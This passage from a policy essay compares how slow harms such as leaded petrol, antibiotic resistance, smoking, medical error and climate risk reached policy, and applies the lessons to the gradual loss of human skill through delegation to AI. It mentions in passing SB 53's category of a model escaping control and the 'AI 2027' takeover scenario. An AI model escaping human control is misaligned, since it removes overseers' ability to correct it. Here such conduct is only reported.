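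The team then estimated the costs and benefits of cutting the limit from 1.10 grams a gallon to 0.10. They calculated the cost with a computer model that finds the cheapest way for refineries to make the fuels people want, comparing the results under the old and new limits. They estimated that in 1986 the rule would keep 172,000 children below 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which the government recommended follow-up. They counted a saving of $3,500 per child, made up of $900 in medical care and $2,600 in extra teaching.

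| Effect of the 0.10-gram limit in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's medical care and extra teaching | 600 |
| Car maintenance | 914 |
| Fuel economy | 187 |
| Less pollution of other kinds | 222 |
| Extra refining cost | −608 |
| **Net benefit** (after rounding) | **1,316** |
| Further benefit from lower blood pressure in men | 5,897 |

The EPA did not rely on the blood-pressure figure because the research was too new. Without it, the gain to children roughly equals the refining cost, and most of the surplus comes from savings on spark plugs, exhaust pipes and oil changes. Someone unconcerned about lead poisoning could have supported the rule for those savings alone. The figure for children is low because it excludes lasting cognitive damage and any benefit to children already below the threshold.

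The EPA cut the limit to 0.10 grams from January 1986. When the EPA (2018) reviewed 15 of its cost-benefit studies, it found that the recommendation for a much stricter lead standard had produced the largest gain, $6.7 billion in net benefits. The 15 studies together had cost about $10 million. The figures also helped defend the reductions. The makers of the additive tried to reverse them in 1978, 1982 and 1985, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF, 2011), a campaign group that favoured the phase-out. By 1999–2002 the share of young American children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood had fallen by 98% since the late 1970s, though reducing lead in paint and food cans also contributed.

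### Antibiotic resistance

An antibiotic kills the bacteria that are vulnerable to it and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Each course of treatment, in a hospital or on a farm, can therefore make the drug slightly less useful to everyone else. The standard estimate, from *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024), is that 1.14 million deaths in 2021 were attributable to resistance and 4.71 million were associated with it.

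Those figures differ because they use different comparisons. Suppose 400 patients catch a resistant strain and 120 (30%) die. If they had caught an ordinary strain of the same bacterium, 80 (20%) would have died. All 120 deaths are associated with resistance, because none would have happened without the infection, but only the extra 40 are attributable to resistance.

Nobody can count either figure directly, so Naghavi and colleagues estimate both in five steps. They first estimate how many deaths involve sepsis, the body's dangerous reaction to an infection. They then estimate what share of infectious deaths come from each type of infection, what share of those come from each bacterium, how often that bacterium resists a given drug, and how much resistance adds to the risk of dying. They use 520 million records, with statistical models to estimate values for countries that have no data.

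A study that followed patients suggests the models can be far off. Researchers tracked 9,496 people with severe hospital infections in 41 Asian hospitals. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* reports that resistance accounted for 19.8% of the deaths, compared with 10.5% in earlier modelling. In the high-income hospitals, resistance made little or no difference to who died. The same resistant bacterium may be far more dangerous in a hospital that lacks alternative drugs.

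The number that brought resistance to world leaders' attention was cruder. In 2014 a review for the British government, led by the economist Jim O'Neill, projected that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050. Naghavi and colleagues acknowledge that scientists criticised the figure, and they also credit it with helping to make resistance a leading health concern. Their own forecast for 2050 is 1.91 million attributable deaths and 8.22 million associated ones. (The review also counted HIV and malaria, so the comparison isn't exact.)

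The projection succeeded in getting antibiotic resistance onto the agenda. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a global plan in 2015, the UN General Assembly held a high-level meeting in 2016, and a second meeting in 2024 produced a declaration with a target of 10% fewer deaths by 2030. Individual countries have done much less since then. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that 173 countries have a national plan, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22% of countries say theirs has enough money and is fully in operation. Governments report this about themselves, so the true share may be lower. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that a draft agreement for a much-delayed ministers' meeting, due to open in Abuja on 6 December 2026, describes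 only about 10% of plans as adequately financed.

Even the measurement of drug resistance is patchy, as only 36% of countries have a reference laboratory that can test for all the resistant bacteria and fungi that WHO monitors. In The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026), Jean-Pierre Nyemazi, who leads WHO's work on resistance, contrasted drug-resistant infections with Covid-19, saying that these infections had killed people for years "without us noticing it".

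### The American bill to pay for new antibiotics

Doctors keep a new antibiotic in reserve to prevent bacteria from becoming resistant to it, so a company with a valuable new drug sells very little of it. Many large drug companies have left the field, and several small ones have gone bankrupt after winning approval for a product. In September 2026 Merck said it would stop US sales of Recarbrio, an antibiotic approved in 2019.

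The PASTEUR Act would deal with this by paying companies for access to an antibiotic, regardless of how much is used. The government would pay a company between $75 million and $300 million a year for each qualifying drug, according to *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development*, by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Britain already runs a version of this scheme through its National Health Service.

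Members of both parties have sponsored the bill since 2020. Its reintroduction in February 2026 was the fourth attempt, according to ContagionLive (2026), and neither chamber had ever held a floor vote on it. According to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers seek to boost new antibiotic development*, the bill was still pending in August, when two senators introduced a more modest bill to help with clinical trials. The newer bill came with a congressional estimate that resistant infections in hospital patients cost the US health system $5.7 billion a year.

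Some of the legislators' hesitation is reasonable. They found the payment scheme complicated and worried that officials would have too much freedom to choose which drugs to reward. Doctors can disagree about a drug's value, as they did over Recarbrio. In CIDRAP's *Merck pulls antibiotic from US market*, one infectious disease specialist regrets the loss of an option against a difficult bacterium, while another doctor, Brad Spellberg, says the drug "was never going to be used" because it was so similar to others. The 2026 bill adds a scoring system to separate drugs that meet a need from those that add little to existing treatments.

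### Why one harm fell and the other did not

Lead had a better indicator than antibiotic resistance. A blood test measured the lead in each child's blood, and about half of it came from a single product. Resistance has many causes, so cutting any one of them has a limited effect. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer et al., 2026) estimates that a 10% reduction in human antibiotic use worldwide would be associated with about 38,000 fewer deaths a year, roughly 3% of the deaths attributable to resistance. The estimate relies on comparisons between countries, which make cause and effect hard to separate, and no minister could promise voters much based on it. However, the good lead data arrived after the first rule on leaded petrol, so they can explain why the United States completed the phase-out and why the industry failed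 to reverse it, but not why it began.

A cheap substitute also helped end the use of leaded petrol. Refiners could replace lead with extra processing or other additives for about $600 million a year, and the EPA expected that cost to fall. Antibiotics have no general substitute. But having a substitute was not enough to end the use of lead, since alternatives had existed since the 1920s and refiners had no reason to pay for them for fifty years.

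Powerful allies help explain why the lead rule succeeded while the PASTEUR Act has yet to become law. The usual argument, based on who bears the costs, predicts the opposite. It holds that policies fail when they impose costs on a few organised firms to benefit a scattered public, and pass easily when a few firms gain and the costs are spread across taxpayers. But General Motors had sold its share of the additive's manufacturer in 1962, and by the 1970s carmakers needed unleaded fuel for their catalytic converters, so one powerful industry stood to benefit from a rule that another resisted. The firms that would gain most from the PASTEUR Act are small, and some go out of business between attempts to pass it.

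The most convincing difference is existing legal authority. The EPA could restrict lead under a law already in force, and because that law gave it duties, a campaign group could ask a court to make it decide. Antibiotic resistance involves doctors, farmers, water companies and nearly 200 governments, and WHO can't give orders to any of them. The PASTEUR Act needs only the US Congress, which has the power to pass it but has to take a new vote and find new money. In the friction model, most of the friction comes from that new vote. Two cases can't prove that this was the main cause, particularly since bacteria evolve and lead doesn't. The order of events does fit, as the first lead rule came three years after Congress created the authority and half a century after the first warning.

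### What a gradual AI harm would have

The imaginary benefits agency has no equivalent of blood lead, because its overturn rate is ambiguous. It could get one fairly cheaply by giving a sample of caseworkers fifty old claims each year to decide without the software. Comparing offices that delegate more with those that delegate less would help to show whether the software had caused any decline in caseworkers' decisions. This comparison has to start before every office delegates its decisions, or researchers will have no unaffected group to measure. Patterson had to estimate a natural level of lead for the same reason, because he could find hardly anyone without the pollution. The lack of a baseline is less of a problem for job losses, because governments already count employment.

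Replacing lead was going to get cheaper each year, but delegation to AI gets more expensive to reverse, because the substitute for the software is a trained person and experienced staff retire. In its second year using the software, the agency could return to human decisions for the cost of one training course, but by the tenth year it would have to rebuild a profession.

In most countries, authority would be split among several bodies. One supervises hospitals, another supervises banks, and a minister runs the benefits agency. Few of them have a legal duty to check whether staff could still do the work unaided, and without such a duty, a campaign group has nothing to ask a court to enforce. The costs would fall on vendors and on managers with budgets to meet, while the benefits would be spread as thinly as they were with lead. Unions and training colleges might be allies, but neither has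 the political influence that carmakers had in 1973.

A rule adopted for another reason could still preserve human skill, much as the catalytic converter helped bring in unleaded petrol. A government might require every benefits agency to be able to keep paying claims for a month if its software failed, only to guard against breakdowns or cyberattacks. To comply, the agency would need people who can decide a claim by hand and would have to keep training them, even if nobody in government had worried about the loss of skill.

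## Reports on smoking, medical error and AI that stood in for a disaster

A publication can give a slow harm a date that the harm itself lacks. The 2014 projection of deaths from drug resistance drew world leaders' attention, although hospitals had seen no unusual event that week. Publications that draw attention this way tend to have a release date reporters can plan for, a source that opponents find hard to dismiss, a number people remember and a remedy an official could adopt.

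Such a report is not a focusing event by Birkland's definition, because nobody is harmed on the day it comes out, but officials and the public do learn of the problem at the same time. If an auditor told a minister privately that caseworkers at the benefits agency could no longer decide claims, she could put the matter off until after the election, whereas a published finding would force her to respond within hours.

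### The Surgeon General's report of January 1964

Doctors had known of strong evidence linking cigarettes to lung cancer since the early 1950s. In 1957 the US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, said publicly that the evidence pointed to smoking as a cause, but little happened. Many members of Congress came from tobacco-growing states, and the tobacco industry routinely replied that scientists disagreed.

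After four health organisations pressed President Kennedy for an inquiry, Burney's successor, Luther Terry, set up a committee that the tobacco industry could hardly call biased. His office listed about 150 candidates and let interested groups, including the industry's trade body, strike out any name. Terry also excluded anyone who had taken a public position on smoking. About half of the ten scientists and doctors he chose were smokers.

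The committee reviewed more than 7,000 articles with the help of over 150 consultants, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. It ran no experiments. For each disease, the members asked how strong its link to smoking was, whether studies agreed, and whether the smoking came before the illness.

Terry released the results on Saturday 11 January 1964, to limit the effect on the stock market and to get into the Sunday papers. About 200 reporters received a 150,000-word document, according to Mother Jones' *1964 The scientist and the lawyer* (1996). Smokers' death rate was 70% higher than non-smokers'. The committee concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men and was the main cause of chronic bronchitis. It was more cautious about women, for whom there was less evidence, and about heart disease. Heart disease killed more male smokers, but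 the committee was not certain that smoking was the cause. Terry later recalled that the report "hit the country like a bombshell".

The committee wrote only that the hazard warranted "appropriate remedial action", without saying what that should be. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, wrote a rule that would have required every pack, and later every advertisement, to warn that smoking was dangerous and "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". According to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, an online archive, the industry got the start dates postponed and then persuaded Congress to override the rule.

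The *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act*, which Congress passed in July 1965, required packs to carry the words "may be hazardous to your health." It required no warning in advertisements and barred the FTC from requiring one until the middle of 1969. The act's opening section (U.S. Congress, 1965) lists its aims as informing the public and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, protecting commerce as far as the first aim allows. States could not require a stronger label either. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, mention a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack. Health groups denounced the federal law as too weak, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965*.

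The 1964 report on smoking put a slow harm on the policy agenda within a weekend, but the first law that resulted from it partly protected the industry from stricter rules. The report's committee had not named a remedy, which left the choice to whoever had the votes in Congress.

### "To Err Is Human"

In late 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a body that advised the US government on health, published *To Err Is Human*, which estimated that errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. The number was memorable because it meant that errors killed more people than road accidents, breast cancer or AIDS, a comparison that *Achieving and Maintaining Safety in Healthcare Requires Unwavering Institutional and Individual Commitments* repeats. The low estimate only just exceeded the number of road deaths, which was about 43,500.

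The estimate came from two older studies in which doctors and nurses had read patients' records, one in New York for 1984 and the other in Utah and Colorado for 1992. In New York, treatment had injured 3.7% of patients, 13.6% of the injured had died, and reviewers blamed errors for 58% of the injuries. American hospitals admitted about 33.6 million people in 1997, which gives the upper figure:

33.6 million × 0.037 × 0.136 × 0.58 ≈ 98,000

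The lower rates in Utah and Colorado gave an estimate of 44,000 deaths. The calculation assumes that hospitals in 1997 were like those in New York in 1984, and that errors caused the same share of fatal injuries as of all injuries.

Clement McDonald and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2000. Many of these patients were very ill and might have died anyway, and the studies had no comparison group. The same difficulty arises in separating deaths attributable to drug resistance from deaths associated with it. In 2001 Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer asked doctors to review 111 deaths in veterans' hospitals, and the doctors rated almost a quarter as at least possibly preventable. But after allowing for disagreement between reviewers and for how ill the patients had been, Hayward and Hofer estimated that better care would have given only about one in 200 of the patients three more months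 of life in good mental health.

Other researchers have produced higher estimates. *Patient Safety Culture in European Hospitals* cites later figures of 250,000 and 440,000 deaths a year. It also gives the 1999 finding as "at least 99,000" deaths, which treats the top of the original range as a minimum. An inaccurate number can shape policy for decades if the people who dispute it agree there is a problem.

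None of the data was new. The New York results were published in 1991, and *The impact of “To Err Is Human” on patient safety in anesthesiology* describes the 1999 report as a summary of decades of research that people had largely ignored. Its publication still changed what researchers did. Stelfox and colleagues counted 5,514 articles on patient safety over ten years. *Chasing Zero Harm in Radiation Oncology* cites their main finding, that such articles rose from 59 to 164 per 100,000 articles in the medical database MEDLINE. The most common topic also changed, from malpractice before the report to organisational culture afterwards. In punctuated equilibrium terms, the policy image had changed from careless doctors to badly designed hospitals. Some of the growth in articles probably reflects funding, because Congress soon provided $50 million a year for patient safety research.

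Unlike Terry's committee, the Institute of Medicine recommended specific remedies. It wanted hospitals to report serious harm to a compulsory national system and less serious errors to voluntary, confidential ones, and it set a target of halving errors within five years. Doctors and hospitals feared that compulsory reports would be used in lawsuits. Almost six years later, Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which included only the voluntary part. The law lets hospitals send reports to independent safety organisations and largely keeps those reports out of court.

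Evidence on whether patients became safer is mixed. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues reviewed 2,341 admissions to ten North Carolina hospitals between 2002 and 2007 and found about 25 harms per 100 admissions, with no significant improvement over the period. Noel Eldridge and colleagues found improvement in the following decade. Among heart attack patients, for example, harmful events fell from 218 to 139 per 1,000 hospital stays between 2010 and 2019. David Bates and colleagues found harm in nearly one in four admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018, and about a quarter of that harm was preventable. The three studies define harm differently, so their rates can't be compared with each other or with the 3.7% in New York. The improvement Eldridge and colleagues found came more than ten years after the report, so it is hard to say how much the report contributed.

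The method would suit delegation to AI, because two studies covering three states were enough to produce a national estimate of deaths from medical error. Suppose a test of caseworkers on old claims found 12% of their unaided decisions wrong, compared with 4% before the agency bought the software. If the agency handles two million claims a year, its caseworkers would make about 13,000 extra wrong decisions in a month without the software. The minister would have to discuss that figure, even though critics would attack it much as they attacked the estimate of 98,000 deaths.

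### The ozone paper of 1985

The discovery of the ozone hole is a borderline case. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light, and the paper suggested that chlorine from industrial chemicals was destroying it. The finding was sudden and credible, and it soon had a memorable name. But governments had signed the Vienna Convention two months earlier. This framework treaty set no limits on the chemicals, but its signatories had already planned talks on a protocol that would. In 1987 they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which was to halve production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that delegates didn't base the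 deal on the hole, because scientists had not yet established its cause. The policy window was already open when the paper appeared, though the paper probably added urgency.

### California's expert report and SB 53

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. In his veto message he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted a law with a firmer basis in evidence. He asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to lead a group that would provide that evidence. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025.

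In their report, Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence should include simulations and historical comparisons as well as harm that has already occurred. They write in terms of policy windows, and one of their examples shows how little a focusing event can achieve. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the computers on the internet. It spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10% of those computers within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses that had let his program spread remained.

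Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations and lists what legislators removed to reduce opposition.

| What the expert group recommended | What SB 53 contains |
|---|---|
| Companies publish their safety practices | Developers with revenue above $500 million publish a safety framework, and a risk summary with each new model |
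| Outsiders assess the risks | Those developers disclose how far they used outside assessors; legislators dropped compulsory audits from 2030 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Covers employees who work on serious risks, but not contractors |
| A system for reporting harm after release | Developers report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, and members of the public may report them too |
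| Ways to update who the law covers | A state department recommends changes every year |

SB 53 is the clearest example of an AI report leading to a law. The office of the Governor of California (2025) pointed to the report when announcing the signature, as did the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills. But the report's influence had limits, because the state Senate passed SB 53 on 28 May, three weeks before the final report, when the bill was mainly about protecting whistleblowers, according to Inside Global Tech's *California frontier AI working group issues final report on frontier model regulation* (2025). A draft of the report had been public since March. The requirements to publish safety information and report incidents, which most resemble the group's advice, were added to the bill later.

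The law does not cover gradual harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion in property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. If the benefits agency's software wrongly refused 300,000 people an average of $4,000 each over ten years, the total would be $1.2 billion, but there would be no incident to report. Although the expert group had already left out AI's effects on work, it had recommended a reporting system broad enough to reveal unexpected harms. Such a system might have produced an indicator for some gradual harms.

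SB 53 created a scheduled policy window. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. This annual review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so anyone who wanted the law to cover slow harms would need to raise that separately.

### The International AI Safety Report

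*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the science of AI risk with the help of more than 100 experts and nominees from over 30 countries. It recommends no policies, so it influences policy through people who do. The California group took its account of AI's abilities and dangers from the first edition, published in January 2025. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 then repeated that edition's three categories of risk and its "evidence dilemma", in which governments may pass useless or harmful rules if they act early but may be too late if they wait.

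Gradual harms are more prominent in the second edition than in the first. Bommasani and colleagues' list of the first edition's systemic risks includes job losses, concentrated markets and threats to privacy, but not the loss of human judgement. The second edition has a section on human autonomy, which covers automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it) and the possibility that weaker decision-making skills would leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors. It mentions remedies such as testing employees periodically and "reliance drills" that check whether they depend too heavily on AI. Bengio and colleagues add that people made to work without AI would also lose some of its benefits.

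They call the possibility that such losses could add up across a society "highly speculative" and say researchers lack methods to measure this. That is a fair description of the evidence, and their caution makes them hard to dismiss. But it also means that the most authoritative publication on AI risk offers no number for this harm, so its findings are hard to turn into a headline. A minister who wanted to postpone the subject could quote it.

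A second expert body, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, may add weight. Its preliminary report, released in July 2026, covers autonomy, among other subjects, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel described the same dilemma, warning that governments that wait for clear evidence may lose the chance to act on it.

### "AI 2027"

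Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a story about the following few years with named months, a race between companies and two endings. They described it as a prediction rather than a recommendation. No committee produced it, though Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on forecasting at OpenAI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it.

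The year in the title was the number people remembered, and it later caused trouble. The authors had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match people at nearly everything, but their median estimates were later, and in November 2025 they added a note to explain this. By then much of the audience had taken 2027 as the forecast. When Kokotajlo moved his date back, a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, complained publicly, according to *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* by Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI forecasts. Marcus calls the scenario a work of fiction. As with the 98,000 deaths, people remembered one figure and not the range it came from. Unlike the death estimate, though, a forecast with a date can visibly fail when that date passes.

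The scenario has drawn attention to its authors but has not led to any law so far. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 cites it in a footnote about when very advanced AI might arrive. In July 2026 the authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, first proposed a remedy, delaying superintelligence until 2040. On 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee, three weeks after public warnings from Anthropic employees had alarmed Congress (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). It is hard to say whether he was invited more because of the scenario or because of that month's news.

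"AI 2027" is about a fast takeover, so it offers little help with slow harms, and readers who find its timetable absurd may also dismiss gradual risks. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) is more relevant. In it, Kokotajlo compares people at AI companies today to managers with AI employees. He expects them to become more like a board of directors that depends on AI systems to explain what the company is doing. The benefits agency ended up in much the same position with software that only read claims.

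### Whether the politics had to be favourable first

Reports may get credit for changes that were coming anyway, and there is good reason to suspect this in California. The legislature had already passed one AI safety bill, the Senate approved SB 53 by 37 votes to none, and the governor had chosen the experts himself. He may have wanted a report because he had already decided to sign something milder. Still, he had blocked the first bill, and the report gave him what he had asked for. But SB 53 was also much weaker than the first bill and had the support of at least one leading AI company, Anthropic, so the report's effect can't be separated from the effect of those differences.

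The smoking report is harder to explain in this way, because Congress was hostile before it and remained so. Burney had delivered a similar message as Surgeon General in 1957 and got little response. By 1964 the evidence had grown and the president had changed, but the committee's composition and the staging of the release probably account for much of the difference in response. Similarly, the New York figures on medical error had been public for eight years before the Institute of Medicine extrapolated them to a national death toll. A debate already under way in 1999 about health insurers and patients' rights may have helped.

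These reports are famous partly because something followed from them. A fair test would also count forgotten commission reports, and it might show that publication has much less effect than these cases imply. Still, the cases suggest that a report can get officials to discuss a harm even when the politics are unfavourable. In Kingdon's terms, it acts on the problem stream. Politics then determines what the law contains, which is how a warning of death from cancer became "may be hazardous" and a compulsory reporting system became a voluntary one.

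Unfavourable politics can also change, and a report is still available when they do. The bar on stricter advertising rules was due to expire in the middle of 1969, so health campaigners knew years ahead when Congress would have to return to cigarettes. In 1970 Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio and changed the label to say that the Surgeon General had determined smoking to be dangerous, close to the wording the FTC had wanted six years earlier.

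## Climate risk in bank supervision

Central banks began supervising climate risk even though no bank had failed because of climate change. They did so under laws that mostly concerned other matters, whereas the American government had restricted lead under a law that Congress wrote to address air pollution. By 2021 the Bank of England was asking Britain's largest banks to estimate their losses if the world warmed by 3.3°C.

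Climate-related financial risk is the chance that climate change, or the response to it, will cost banks, insurers and investors money. Financial supervisors, who often work inside a central bank, check that banks and insurers can pay what they owe.

### The insurance report and Carney's speech

The Bank of England's work on climate risk began in 2013, when the British government's environment department wrote to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, to invite a report. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the government collects reports on how public services and important industries are preparing for a changing climate. The PRA surveyed 30 insurers and held discussions with the industry. Its report, *The impact of climate change on the UK insurance sector* (2015), was the Bank's first publication on the subject.

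The PRA has two main legal objectives for insurers: to keep them safe and sound, and to help protect their policyholders. In its report, it considered climate change only for how it might affect those objectives. It took the science from the UN's climate panel and offered no view of its own. Insurance was a natural place to start, because insurers already pay for storm damage and may owe money on a policy decades after selling it. The PRA found no emergency, judging insurers reasonably well equipped for current storms and floods because they could raise prices every year and had to hold enough capital to survive a one-in-200-year loss.

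Mark Carney, the Bank's governor, spoke at the Lloyd's insurance market on the day the report came out. His speech, *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon* (Carney, 2015), explained why nobody was dealing with the larger danger. Central banks look about two years ahead when they set interest rates and about ten when they consider financial stability, and companies and politicians have short horizons too. The worst effects of climate change lie beyond all of these horizons, so by the time climate change clearly threatens the financial system, Carney said, "it may already be too late".

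The politics were favourable. Governments were due to meet in Paris ten weeks later to negotiate a climate agreement. Carney also chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across the large economies. The G20's finance ministers had already asked the FSB to look into climate risk.

### Three kinds of risk

Carney and the PRA divided climate risk into three types, each leading to a kind of loss that supervisors already had to monitor.

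| Risk | Example | Familiar loss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | A flood ruins a house that secures a mortgage | Insurance claims and unpaid loans |
| Transition | A new carbon tax makes a coal mine unprofitable | Falling shares and bonds, and unpaid loans |
| Liability | Flood victims sue an oil company | Claims on the company's liability insurance |

The evidence was strongest for physical risk. Lloyd's estimated that 20 centimetres of sea-level rise since the 1950s had increased insured losses from Superstorm Sandy in New York by 30%. The precedent for liability risk was asbestos, which was expected to cost insurers $85 billion in the United States, often decades after they sold the policies. Most climate lawsuits had failed by 2015, and Carney warned against taking the comparison with asbestos too far.

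Transition risk, the risk of financial losses from the shift to a low-carbon economy, probably did the most to make a slow harm urgent. Rising seas may take a century to reach a particular street, but a government can pass a carbon tax next year. Keeping warming to 2°C would leave most of the world's proven oil, gas and coal in the ground, and companies that produce or depend heavily on energy accounted for about a third of the world's shares and bonds. A supervisor could ask how a carbon tax would affect an insurer's investments without judging whether the tax was a good idea.

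This is mandate translation, in which officials restate a slow harm as a risk that existing law already requires them to control. The PRA had to show only that climate change could cost an insurer money, not that it was bad for people. In punctuated equilibrium terms, the issue gained a second policy image, as a financial risk, and a venue where that image was grounds for action. Mandate translation also doesn't require a new legislative vote, the step that has held up the PASTEUR Act.

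### From voluntary disclosure to supervision

Carney began with a mild proposal that companies should publish their climate risks to a common standard, because nearly 400 disclosure schemes already existed and investors couldn't easily compare the results. The FSB set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures in December 2015, with the businessman Michael Bloomberg as chair. The task force published voluntary recommendations in 2017.

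In December 2017, eight authorities founded the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), through which central banks and supervisors share methods. It had 143 members by January 2025 (NGFS, 2025). Meanwhile, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) turned its attention from insurers to banks. In *Transition in thinking* (2018), it asked bank boards to consider the report's findings and promised to consult on what supervisors would expect of them.

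The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published those expectations, the first of their kind, in April 2019. In *Enhancing banks’ and insurers’ approaches to managing the financial risks* (2019), it told firms to make a named senior manager responsible for climate risk, include it in their ordinary risk management, test themselves against long-term scenarios and develop a way of disclosing what they found. It also listed the existing rules to read alongside each expectation. For example, banks already had to assess whether they held enough capital for the risks they ran, so the PRA told them to include any material climate risks in that assessment. Three and a half years after the speech at Lloyd's, supervisors could raise climate risk with a bank's board.

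### What the 2008 crisis had already built

Bank supervisors took up climate risk without a climate disaster in the banking system, but the financial crisis of 2007–09 had already shaped their institutions. After that crisis, Congress gave the US Federal Reserve extra duties to protect financial stability. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, and Britain replaced its financial regulator with a new system that included the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). Carney modelled his disclosure task force on one that the FSB had used to improve banks' reporting after the crisis.

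This is weaker evidence than it first appears that regulators can address slow harms without a crisis. It may show only that they can use powers left over from a different crisis. This caveat applies less to the first step, because governments supervised insurers' solvency long before 2008, and more to the later work on the financial system as a whole, including the stress test.

### The 2021 stress test

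In a stress test, banks calculate their losses in an imagined bad future. The Bank of England launched its first climate test in June 2021. It covered large insurers and seven banks and building societies, which together made about 70% of bank lending to British households and businesses. Each firm estimated the losses over 30 years on the loans and investments it held at the end of 2020, in three scenarios. The Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) gives the main figures.

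| | Early action | Late action | No additional action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price per tonne | Rises from about $30 to just under $900 by 2050 | Stays at $30 until 2030, then passes $1,000 by 2050 | No new climate policy |
| Warming by the end | 1.8°C | 1.8°C | 3.3°C |
| Banks' loan losses | Above normal, but lower than with late action | More than double the normal rate, or about £110 billion extra | Just over 50% above the normal rate |

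Averaged across the firms and scenarios, the losses equalled a fall of about 10 to 15% in annual profits. The Bank thought firms could bear the costs of moving to a low-carbon economy without much damage to their capital. About 40% of the extra £110 billion in losses came in the first five years of the delayed transition, when the scenario also included a recession. The scenario without new policy was worst for insurers. British general insurers expected their average yearly losses to rise by about 50% by the end of that scenario, and the Bank's staff thought the increase could be up to four times larger than firms had estimated.

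These figures are very uncertain. When several firms estimated losses on the same corporate customers, the highest estimates averaged about ten times the lowest. Holding the loans fixed for 30 years pushes the estimated losses up, because a real bank would stop lending to a failing coal company. But the test left out banks' trading losses and any conflict or migration that climate change might cause.

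Doing nothing looks cheaper than acting late if only banks' loan losses are counted. The Bank didn't draw that conclusion, and pointed out that damage in the scenario without new policy would keep growing after the 30 years ended. But the result shows a drawback of treating a slow harm as a financial risk. A supervisor measures the harm that reaches banks' accounts during the test period, and even an unusually long test can miss most of it.

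Some of the harm also falls on households, which weren't the test's main focus. Insurers' answers implied that, with no new climate policy, about 7% of the households they covered might have to go without insurance because nobody would insure the house or because they couldn't afford the price. That would shift risk from insurers to those households.

### The charge that supervisors exceeded their mandate

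In *Testimony of John H. Cochrane to US Senate Committee on Banking* (2021), the economist argued that climate change posed "no measurable risk to the financial system". He said regulators can't foresee financial risks more than about five years ahead, and nothing in the climate would threaten the whole system within that time. Banks failed in 2008 because of bad mortgage investments they had made in 2006, rather than decades earlier. Industries had also declined before without causing a banking crisis, as when cars replaced horses. He thought regulators were neglecting more plausible dangers, such as a worse pandemic or a war over Taiwan.

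Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, accepted the climate science and came to a similar view. In *Climate Change and Financial Stability*, Waller (2023) said that a threat to the financial system has to be both fairly near and very large. In the Fed's 2022 stress test, the largest US banks lost more than $600 billion in a hypothetical severe recession and still had over twice the minimum capital. American banks' assets reprice in less than five years on average, so the banks have time to adjust. Detroit lost two thirds of its population without endangering the financial system, and Waller asked why a shrinking coastal city would be different. He found it more plausible that insurers might abandon a region all at once, but he thought the banks could absorb that too.

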